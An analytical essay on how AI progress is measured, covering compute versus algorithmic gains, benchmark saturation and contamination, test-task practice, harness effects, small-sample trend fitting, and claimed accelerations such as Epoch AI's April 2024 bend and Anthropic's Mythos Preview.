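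The estimated speed-up also depends partly on unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, made without the newest models, was 1.7 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other kinds of work.

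Readers can't check much of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR said that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover a detailed description of the data METR saw and, as thezvi notes, METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR.

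McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and it fits the claim that methods matter, because competitors would value a list of effective methods. But the redactions also mean that the public evidence about compute is largely METR's word. METR saw the relevant figures and says it took no payment from Anthropic, so its conclusion deserves more weight than an outside estimate. However, that conclusion applies to only one company, and OpenAI has attributed its faster progress in pretraining partly to investment in compute.

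### Compute that the final run leaves out

Even if we knew exactly how much compute every final training run used, we couldn't completely separate the gains from compute and from better methods, because developers use a lot of compute to find those methods. Before a large run, they train many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent over ten times as much on research and training compute in 2024 as on the final run of GPT-4.5.

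A company could therefore keep its final runs at the same size, triple its spending on experiments and produce better models each year. All of the improvement would look like algorithmic progress on a chart of final-run compute, even though much of it came from the extra compute used for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better methods account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, but it counts compute for experiments as an input to those methods. The essay also estimates that AI tools had made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast but had sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%, partly because faster engineers still need compute to run their experiments.

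Synthetic data (training text written by a model) and distillation also move compute out of the final run, because a smaller model is trained partly on the output of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens and uses it to write 2 trillion tokens of training text. The developer then trains a small model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens that include this text.

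| What the count includes | Compute credited to the small model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Its own training run | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Its own run and the writing of the synthetic text | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Both of these and the large model's training | 11.5 × 10²⁵ |

If the small model is as good as an older model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting only the small model's own training run gives an 11-fold gain in efficiency. The widest count, which includes the large model's training, gives no gain. Either count can be appropriate, depending on the purpose. The developer may have trained the large model anyway, to sell it or to help train a dozen small ones, and it would then be unfair to attribute all of its compute to a single small model. But a competitor without such a large model couldn't get the same result with only 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

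The final-run figure helps estimate what it would take to train a similar model once the methods and synthetic data exist, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a company's total compute stopped growing. The company would then have to choose between larger final runs, more experiments and more synthetic data, and progress in methods would probably slow too. McCandlish's claim that recent gains came largely from algorithms is consistent with this. According to IT之家, he also called compute an important foundation for AI research and development, and argued that rules based only on the size of individual training runs would miss some capable models.

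## Can scores from different generations be compared?

Scores from two model generations can usually show which model is better, but they are a poor guide to how much better. Near the bottom and top of a benchmark's range, scores barely change even when capability does. Newer models have often been trained more on the type of task in the test, and testers tend to give them better tools and let them reason for longer. Combining many benchmarks into one index solves some of these problems, but the size of the index's units depends on a statistical assumption.

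### Tests that are too easy or too hard

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, shows how saturation distorts comparisons. The table gives expected scores for models spaced 10 ECI points apart, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of the test's slope (0.21) and difficulty (145.4).

| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.2% | |
| 125 | 1.4% | 1 |
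| 135 | 10% | 9 |
| 145 | 48% | 38 |
| 155 | 88% | 40 |
| 165 | 98% | 10 |
| 175 | 99.8% | 1 |

Every step is the same size on the index, but the ARC-AGI score alone would show almost no progress at first, then a large jump, then a plateau. Epoch AI points out that models of very different capability get similar scores near 0% and 100%.

Models can cross the steep part of the curve very quickly. In *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, Pillay (2024) reported that the available models solved only 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3. In log-odds, that gain is as large as a rise from 50% to 94%. This large improvement didn't all happen in a month, because models had been getting better at mathematics for years while their FrontierMath scores would have stayed close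 to zero.

Tests also stop measuring improvement once models score near the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. METR's time horizon has an upper limit too. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on.

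The best remedy is to link easier and harder tests through models that score in the middle range of both, as the ECI does. METR instead links its tests by how long people work on each task. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours.

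Links to the newest tests are the weakest. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most models still score near the bottom. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on unsolved problems. This would let tests measure much higher levels of ability, but nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is, so comparing two models that had solved different ones would be hard.

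### Test questions in the training data

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have seen them in training and be able to recall them. This is called contamination. It tends to favour newer models, because the longer a test has been public, the more copies of it can end up in training data.

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, covering exact matches, near-duplicates and reworded tasks. Doing this for trillions of tokens of pretraining text is much harder, and outsiders can't do it without access to the text.

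Another remedy is to test the models on material newer than all of them. This rules out copied answers, but some models may still know the subject better from training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) compared models from the same family that forecast series of numbers, testing them on identical series published after all of them had been trained. It found that familiarity from pretraining still gave an advantage. These were not language models, so the finding is only suggestive here.

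A new test can also be unfair to an old model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that language models did worse when their pretraining text and the test came from different years, especially when the test was newer. The effect was clear for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but not for one with 20 million. If GPT-4 scores below a newer model on a test written in 2026, part of the gap may reflect the age of GPT-4's training data. Newer models can have the same problem with old tests, although contamination raises their scores.

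### Practice at the type of task

A model can also be trained for a test without seeing any of its questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. Giving older and newer base models the same training of this kind almost eliminated the newer models' lead over older ones with the same compute. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models gained far more from it than newer ones.

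The researchers then recreated the gap using only older models, by giving copies of them the practice. The practised copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead of about 7 and 19 points. When both groups received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. This makes practice a much more convincing explanation for the newer models' lead than the first result alone would.

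Practice also affects how much progress there seems to have been. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute for models from before November 2023, and a second line that included later models. The area between the two lines was about a sixth as large after all the models had equal practice.

Unequal practice can hide the benefit of scale as well as exaggerate progress. On MMLU, every model in the Pythia family did no better than guessing, so making them larger appeared useless. After practice, they followed much the same trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models, which had scored far higher before it. Among the older models in general, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP without practice, but at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after 64,000 practice examples. Unequal practice may also help explain the uneven base-model scores that Zhang and colleagues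 found.

Whether gains from practice are real depends on the skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on MMLU without lettered options, comparing the probabilities the models gave to each answer instead. The newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, so they had become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing noticeably more. But a model that has practised fixing software bugs may be more useful to a programmer, even if it is no better at anything else.

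Giving every model the same training on the kind of task being tested is the best way to find out what compute or better methods contributed. But the study covered models with up to 70 billion parameters, from before reasoning models became common, and outsiders usually can't repeat it on closed frontier models. Epoch AI says that developers can still optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively. Searching for copied questions doesn't solve this, because training a model on 1,535 command-line tasks prepares it for a command-line benchmark even if none of the questions match.

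### Tools, settings and thinking time

A benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats it as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. Settings include how long the model may reason. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies instructions and tools such as web search or a place to run code. The scoring rule can matter just as much. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, each independent of the others. Its chance of passing is 50% with one attempt, 94% if at least one of four attempts must succeed, and 6% if all four must succeed.

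In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar, game-like environments. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether a chart uses their best published scores or their standard ones.

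Astra's 100% is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable software, but its 70.3% is the better score for comparing it with other models. That comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because even a standard set-up may suit some models more than others.

Anthropic's comparison of its own models with OpenAI's has a similar weakness, because only Claude ran at its best internal settings, as 机器之心 notes. In Kaplan's figures, Fable 5.2 leads Astra by just 3 AECI points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, that is the difference between 50% and 57%, which the difference in settings could easily account for. Simply comparing these scores with the public ECI can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's version adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the index.

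This problem is even worse for comparisons across generations, because tools and prompts improve along with models. Few people build good agent software for a model that has already been replaced. Retesting can change the result a lot. When METR did it, GPT-5's measured gain over GPT-4 more than doubled. But retesting is possible only while the developer still offers the old model.

Where possible, the best way to compare old and new models is to run them in the same set-up, then run each in its own best set-up, and report both scores. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applied this idea to forecasts of agents' scores on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. It made separate predictions for agents whose tools and prompts had been optimised only a little and for those whose tools and prompts had been optimised extensively.

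*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) instead expresses the benefit of a tool or prompt as an equivalent increase in training compute, by comparing a small model that has the enhancement with a larger one that doesn't. If each tenfold increase in compute normally adds 10 points and a tool adds 5, the tool is equivalent to about a 3.2-fold increase in compute. This method overestimates the enhancement's value if the larger model was trained on too little text, as Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters was, because the extra compute then improved the larger model less than it should have.

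### What does a ten-point gain mean?

Even with equal practice and equal tools, we would still need units that mean the same thing at every level. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a rough doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of 10 points would roughly quadruple it. The same 10 points could therefore add 30 minutes to a 10-minute horizon or 12 hours to a 4-hour one.

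The equal spacing comes largely from the formula, which assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. On any one benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues chose this shape because it is simple and because scores roughly follow such a curve as compute grows or time passes.

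Suppose the index gives three successive models scores of 110, 130 and 150. We could change these to 110, 130 and 170, redraw the curve for every benchmark to match, and predict exactly the same test results. Both versions rank the models in the same order, but the first shows steady progress and the second shows acceleration. The benchmark results favour the first only if we have good reason to believe the curves have the original S-shape.

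Time horizons have more natural units, but taking them literally gives odd results. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the increase was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, while on a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how much more capable the newer model is in general.

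The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that aren't yet saturated, among other qualities, which in practice means tests that current models still partly fail. This makes sense because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But test designers tend to write new tests about whatever developers are working on. Suppose each generation gains 10 points in general knowledge and 30 in coding. An index that weights both equally rises by 20 points. If new tests increase the weight of coding to three quarters, the index rises by 25 points with the next generation, and progress seems to have sped up when it hasn't.

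One remedy is to give old and new models the same fixed, varied set of tests, although saturation limits how long such a set can last. Ho and colleagues also suggest describing gains relative to familiar models. On their scale, o1-mini at its high setting was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They acknowledge that people have only vague intuitions about what such a step means. A claim that progress has accelerated is safest when it holds across several reasonable scales and mixes of tests.

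### Do many imperfect measures add up to a good one?

Defenders of generational comparisons reply that many measures agree despite their flaws. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks usually predicted the horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, their formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours, close to METR's own estimates. The two methods would be unlikely to agree this well if neither measured anything real.

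Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four metrics and found that several clearly accelerated in 2024. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, reports that practical uses of AI grew quickly as models caught up with human experts on benchmarks, so the improvement is unlikely to be purely an artefact of measurement.

But agreement is weaker evidence when the measures share the same flaws. Both the ECI and METR's tasks rely heavily on work with easily checked answers, such as coding, which developers can also most easily train for with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The two measures also changed in similar ways as models improved. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning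 models. METR's suite combines short, single-step tasks with longer ones. As with the ten-token answers in the earlier example, a model completes a long task only if it gets every step right. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks, which happened at about the same time.

Practical use is more independent evidence of capability than benchmark scores, since customers don't pay for a model because of the shape of a benchmark curve. However, it also depends on price, speed and how easy a product is to use. High scores don't guarantee that a model is useful. By 2018, language models had passed human scores on one test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

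The defenders' argument establishes that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, because that conclusion would be wrong only if shared flaws reversed the models' order on a wide range of tests and in everyday use. It gives much weaker support to estimates of how large the gains are. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90%, while progress on METR's time horizons accelerated by only 40%, six months later. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that is another of the four metrics.

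## How much can a few releases show about a trend?

Three or four releases are enough to show that models have improved, but they are poor evidence of how fast they are improving or whether progress is speeding up. The sample is small, outsiders often have to guess how much compute a release took, successive models from one company are closely related, and companies choose which models the public sees. These problems apply to two prominent claims of acceleration, one about the spring of 2024 and the other about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

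### Fitting a line to three or four points

Suppose a developer releases three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and they score 100, 112 and 120 on some index. The best-fitting straight line rises by 10 points per release and explains 99% of the variation in the scores, so the trend looks reliable.

But a straight line has two unknowns, its level and its slope, so three points leave only one piece of information (one degree of freedom) for estimating how far scores scatter around the line. That estimate is very unreliable, because three noisy points can easily happen to line up. The 95% confidence interval for the slope therefore extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimated slope, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Here the standard error is 1.15 points, so the interval runs from about −5 to 25 points per release. This range includes zero,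 so the three scores on their own are compatible with no trend.

With a fourth release, the multiplier drops from 12.7 to 4.3. If the fourth model scored 132, the estimated slope would be 10.4 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 12.8. This interval is much narrower, but it assumes that the true relation is a straight line. Three releases can hardly test that assumption, since the invented curves below all pass within 3 points of every known score.

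| Release | Score | Straight line | Flattening curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 112 | 111 | 112 | 109 |
| 3 | 120 | 121 | 120 | 121 |
| 4 | unknown | 131 | 124 | 137 |
| 5 | unknown | 141 | 124 | 157 |

Errors of a few points are realistic. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 121 to 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5.2, which has been evaluated on harder tests, has an interval of 152 to 155. With errors of that size, a fourth score of 128 would not be enough to tell whether progress was steady or flattening.

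Real releases give even wider intervals. A straight line fitted to METR's first time-horizon estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Epoch AI's figures for their training compute, on logarithmic axes, implies that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 3.3. The 95% interval runs from a 45-fold fall to a nearly 500-fold rise. Adding GPT-5, at Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, raises the best estimate to 5.2 and narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 43, which still includes 1, meaning no effect. Hardly anyone thinks more compute shortens the horizon, but the reasons for ruling that out come from controlled experiments and comparisons of many models.

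### Errors in the compute estimates

The usual way of fitting a line assumes that we know the values on the horizontal axis exactly, but we only have estimates of training compute for closed models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its interval for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten, from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Random errors of this kind tend to flatten the fitted slope. They spread the points out sideways without changing the scores, so the same rise in scores appears to take a larger increase in compute. In a large sample, the size of the effect is roughly

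fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the models' true compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and E is the variance of the errors. If GPT-5's interval is also a 90% interval, the typical error is about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that hardly matters, because their compute differs by four orders of magnitude. But recent frontier models are much closer together. If their true compute also varies by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, V and E are equal, and the fitted slope is half the true one. A forecaster could easily conclude from this that extra compute had stopped paying off at the frontier.

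With only a few releases, a single error can also make the slope too steep. GPT-5's time horizon was about 25 times GPT-4's by METR's first estimates. That gain came with nearly ten times the compute if GPT-5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but with no extra compute if it took 2 × 10²⁵.

Some compute estimates are worse because they are circular. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from their benchmark scores. If a model scores unusually well for its compute, this method overestimates its compute, which moves the model towards the trend line and makes the relation between scores and compute look tighter than it is. Such figures may be reasonable guesses for a database, but a test of whether compute predicts scores should exclude them.

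### Successive models are closely related

The confidence intervals above also assume that each release strays from the trend independently of the others. But a company's successive models share training data, code and staff, even when they don't share a base model. If the company finds a better way to filter its data, every model it trains afterwards may score above the old trend line.

Survey statisticians use a rule of thumb for correlated results. If *n* results come in groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ within each group, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results. Twelve releases built on three base models, four on each, would provide about as much information as 3.5 independent releases if their deviations from the trend had a correlation of 0.8 within each group.

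Epoch AI's data for September 2026 includes 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record when they came out, ten of them from OpenAI. Two of the ten, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that work longer on each answer, and they beat the originals by less than half a point. A line through all 13 describes the record well enough, but it rests on much less evidence than 13 separate tests would provide.

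Counting only record-setting models also makes a trend look smoother than it is. A list of records can only go up, because it leaves out every release that falls short, and it favours models whose scores were too high by chance.

### Which models reach the chart

Developers decide which models to release, and they have good reasons to hold back one that disappoints. Suppose a company trains five models, which improve on its previous best by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 points, and releases only those that gain at least 3. The released models gain an average of 5.7 points, while the average for all five is 4. Someone who predicts the next training run's gain from the released models will be too optimistic.

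A model can also be missing from a series of releases for reasons unrelated to its capability. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A chart of public releases therefore shows one model after GPT-6 in this period, although OpenAI had developed at least two.

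Other companies hold back their strongest models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 while conceding that it trailed Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Only selected technology and cybersecurity companies had access to Mythos Preview, so a chart of generally available models would have understated Anthropic's progress that month.

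The apparent trend also depends on how companies name their models. If OpenAI originally meant to call GPT-4.5 "GPT-5", renaming it removed a disappointing model from the main sequence. One model can have two names. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, as two configurations of the same new model, one with extra safeguards for general use and one for trusted partners. Counting them as separate releases would count one training run twice.

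Shelving weak models exaggerates the return on a typical training run, while keeping strong ones private understates a company's progress. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger, and the balance probably changes from year to year.

### Frequent releases make each step look small

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 almost two years after GPT-4, but it released GPT-5.5 less than nine months after GPT-5, with several models in between. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for the main models in that period, leaving out the Pro and coding versions.

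| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |

The total gain was 8.7 points, or about 12 a year. But no single step was larger than 4 points, and the intervals overlap for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a reviewer comparing each model with the last could reasonably have called every one a minor update. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was larger, at 11.4 points, but the rate was only about 6 a year. Comparing models released a fixed time apart is therefore safer than comparing each version with the one before.

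More frequent releases can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. If a company's models improve by 1 point every month and it releases one a year, its best public model is on average 6 points behind what it could release. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The switch adds 5.5 points to the publicly visible improvement, although the models are still improving at the same rate.

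In its April 2026 report on acceleration, Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing the data in four ways. One version used only models that set records, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day. One of these carried each record forward until the next, and the other interpolated between records. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

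### Did progress speed up in April 2024?

Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but only 17 of them set a record. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to those 17 scores, then a line with one bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the best score rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

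A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise the extra flexibility. Lower scores are better.

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The evidence favours the bend by 13.5 to 1 under AIC and by 5.7 to 1 under BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. That is fairly good evidence but not overwhelming. AIC's penalty is too light for small samples, and the usual correction for 17 data points reduces its ratio to about 4 to 1. Searching thousands of dates for the best bend also gives the model more freedom to fit the data than either score accounts for.

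The size and date of the change are less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the bend, and three of those date from December 2021 and January 2022, when few scores were available. The interval for one of those three, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127, which is wider than the whole gain from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. However, it did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, in which progress speeds up gradually instead of from a particular month.

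The April 2026 report compared a broader set of eight kinds of curve, including exponential growth. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. For forecasters, this is a better test than how well a curve fits past data, since a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

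Across the three metrics on which progress sped up, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. On this account, progress sped up because developers began to build reasoning models, which started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, rather than because a single trend steepened in April 2024. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

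One objection to the reasoning account is that the faster trend in time horizons began too early. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates its start to around February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

Part of the explanation may be that a bend can't represent a sudden jump, because its two halves have to meet. Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives separate ECI lines for reasoning models, which gain 14 points a year, and other models, which gain 6. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models. Fitting a bend to a jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth would therefore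 date the change to early that year.

This removes much of the conflict over dates, but it doesn't prove that reasoning caused the acceleration. Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model and nearly every earlier one as not, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing later models with earlier ones. As the April report acknowledges, developers also expanded reinforcement learning and test-time compute over the same few months. The evidence for a real acceleration at some point in 2024 is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

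Even the better-supported trend predicts individual models' scores only roughly. For a record-setting model released in early December 2026, the September update predicts an ECI of about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. The width of that interval equals roughly eight months of progress at the fitted rate.

### Did Mythos Preview pack eight months of progress into two?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted two joined lines to its own index, the AECI, and compared their slopes. It did this three times, placing the break at a different one of the three preceding models each time. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the break was.

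*Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from the top of that range. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, so two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one. But Mythos Preview is the only model after that break, so the steeper slope is just the size of one jump divided by the time it took, and its error can't be estimated. If the break is at Opus 4.5 instead, the speed-up is 1.86-fold over about four and a half months, which also gives about eight months of progress, but in more than twice the time.

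The essay also gives a lower figure. Its author read scores of about 153 and 161 off Anthropic's chart. That 8-point gain would previously have taken about six months. Anthropic describes the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large, because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for the model. It later gave Mythos 5 a 95% interval of about ±4 points. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had independent errors of that size, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points, equivalent to less than two months of progress at the earlier rate or more than ten. The uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since the two models took many of the same tests.

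The result also depends on the announcement date. A gain of 8 points in two months is about three times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the gain would have been only 1.5 times the earlier rate. If it had announced the model one month earlier, the gain would have been about six times that rate. Safety testing or a product schedule could easily move an announcement by that much.

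Extrapolation makes these differences much larger. The essay assumes that METR's time horizon had been doubling every three months and that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. On that basis, 8.6 months of progress gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours, while six months gives 48. The essay then extrapolates at one doubling a month, which gives more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The author presents this as hypothetical, warns against putting much confidence in it and thinks the jump was probably an outlier.

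Thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos's position above the trend to its extra size. If that is right, the gain came from moving to a larger class of model, which Anthropic can't do every two months. Anthropic credits the gain to specific advances by human researchers but hasn't published the details.

What happened over the next few months fits a single step better than a steeper trend. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had both landed on the old trend line. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it, at 162.1 points, which Anthropic considered statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 at 161.3. From Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5 in July, the gain was about 9 points, a rate of roughly 20 a year. That is around 1.25 times the earlier rate, not 4.28 times. (This mixes a score read off a chart in April with one published in July, and Anthropic re-estimates the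 whole index each time.)

Anthropic's slope ratio could not show this slowdown, because the method counts only models that set a new record. Any number of ordinary releases can follow an exceptional one without changing the ratio. Re-estimated scores can also mislead. In the figures Kaplan published in December, Fable 5's score of 169.9 differs from Mythos 5's by more than 8 points, although the two are the same underlying model. That gap is about as large as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so scores from different editions of the index should not go on the same chart.

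The jump also looks less remarkable for the industry as a whole. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026 and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. Both were within 2 points of the trend for record-setting models. Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI as much as pulling ahead of the trend.

One model is enough to establish that a new ability exists. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that newer, harder cybersecurity benchmarks confirm Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting weaknesses in code. Some older tests had hidden the jump because models were already close to the maximum score. That finding doesn't depend on where anyone draws a trend line, but only results from later models can show whether progress will continue at the same pace.

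By November 2026 there was evidence from models other than Mythos Preview. Thezvi thinks it is defensible to read the public models alone as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's assessment rule out that reading. Those models are better evidence of a lasting acceleration than Mythos Preview was by itself. However, outsiders can't examine them, and METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

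## How have forecasts based on past generations turned out?

Forecasters who expected AI to keep improving quickly have so far done better than those who expected a plateau. But some were right partly for the wrong reasons. Since 2024, training compute has grown less than they expected, and much of the progress has come from reasoning training and better methods. The sceptics also got some facts right, although some of the conclusions people drew from those facts turned out to be wrong.

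### The scaling hypothesis of 2020

*The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) uses GPT-3 to argue that intelligence comes mostly from simple learning algorithms applied to varied data on a very large scale. Before GPT-3, Branwen had suspected that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that models much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and its curve didn't bend, so Branwen came to expect another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in scale.

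Training compute took about five years to grow by that much. GPT-4 fell a little short of that increase, and GPT-4.5 reached it, with between 300 and 1,400 times GPT-3's compute. Branwen also guessed that models would saturate many benchmarks of the time once they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 largely did so with about 1.8 trillion, if Erdil's estimate of its size is right.

The forecast of how organisations would respond to GPT-3 was much less accurate. *The Scaling Hypothesis* said many were unlikely to change their research plans, let alone start an "arms race". Within two years, DeepMind, Google and Meta had all trained language models at least as large as GPT-3.

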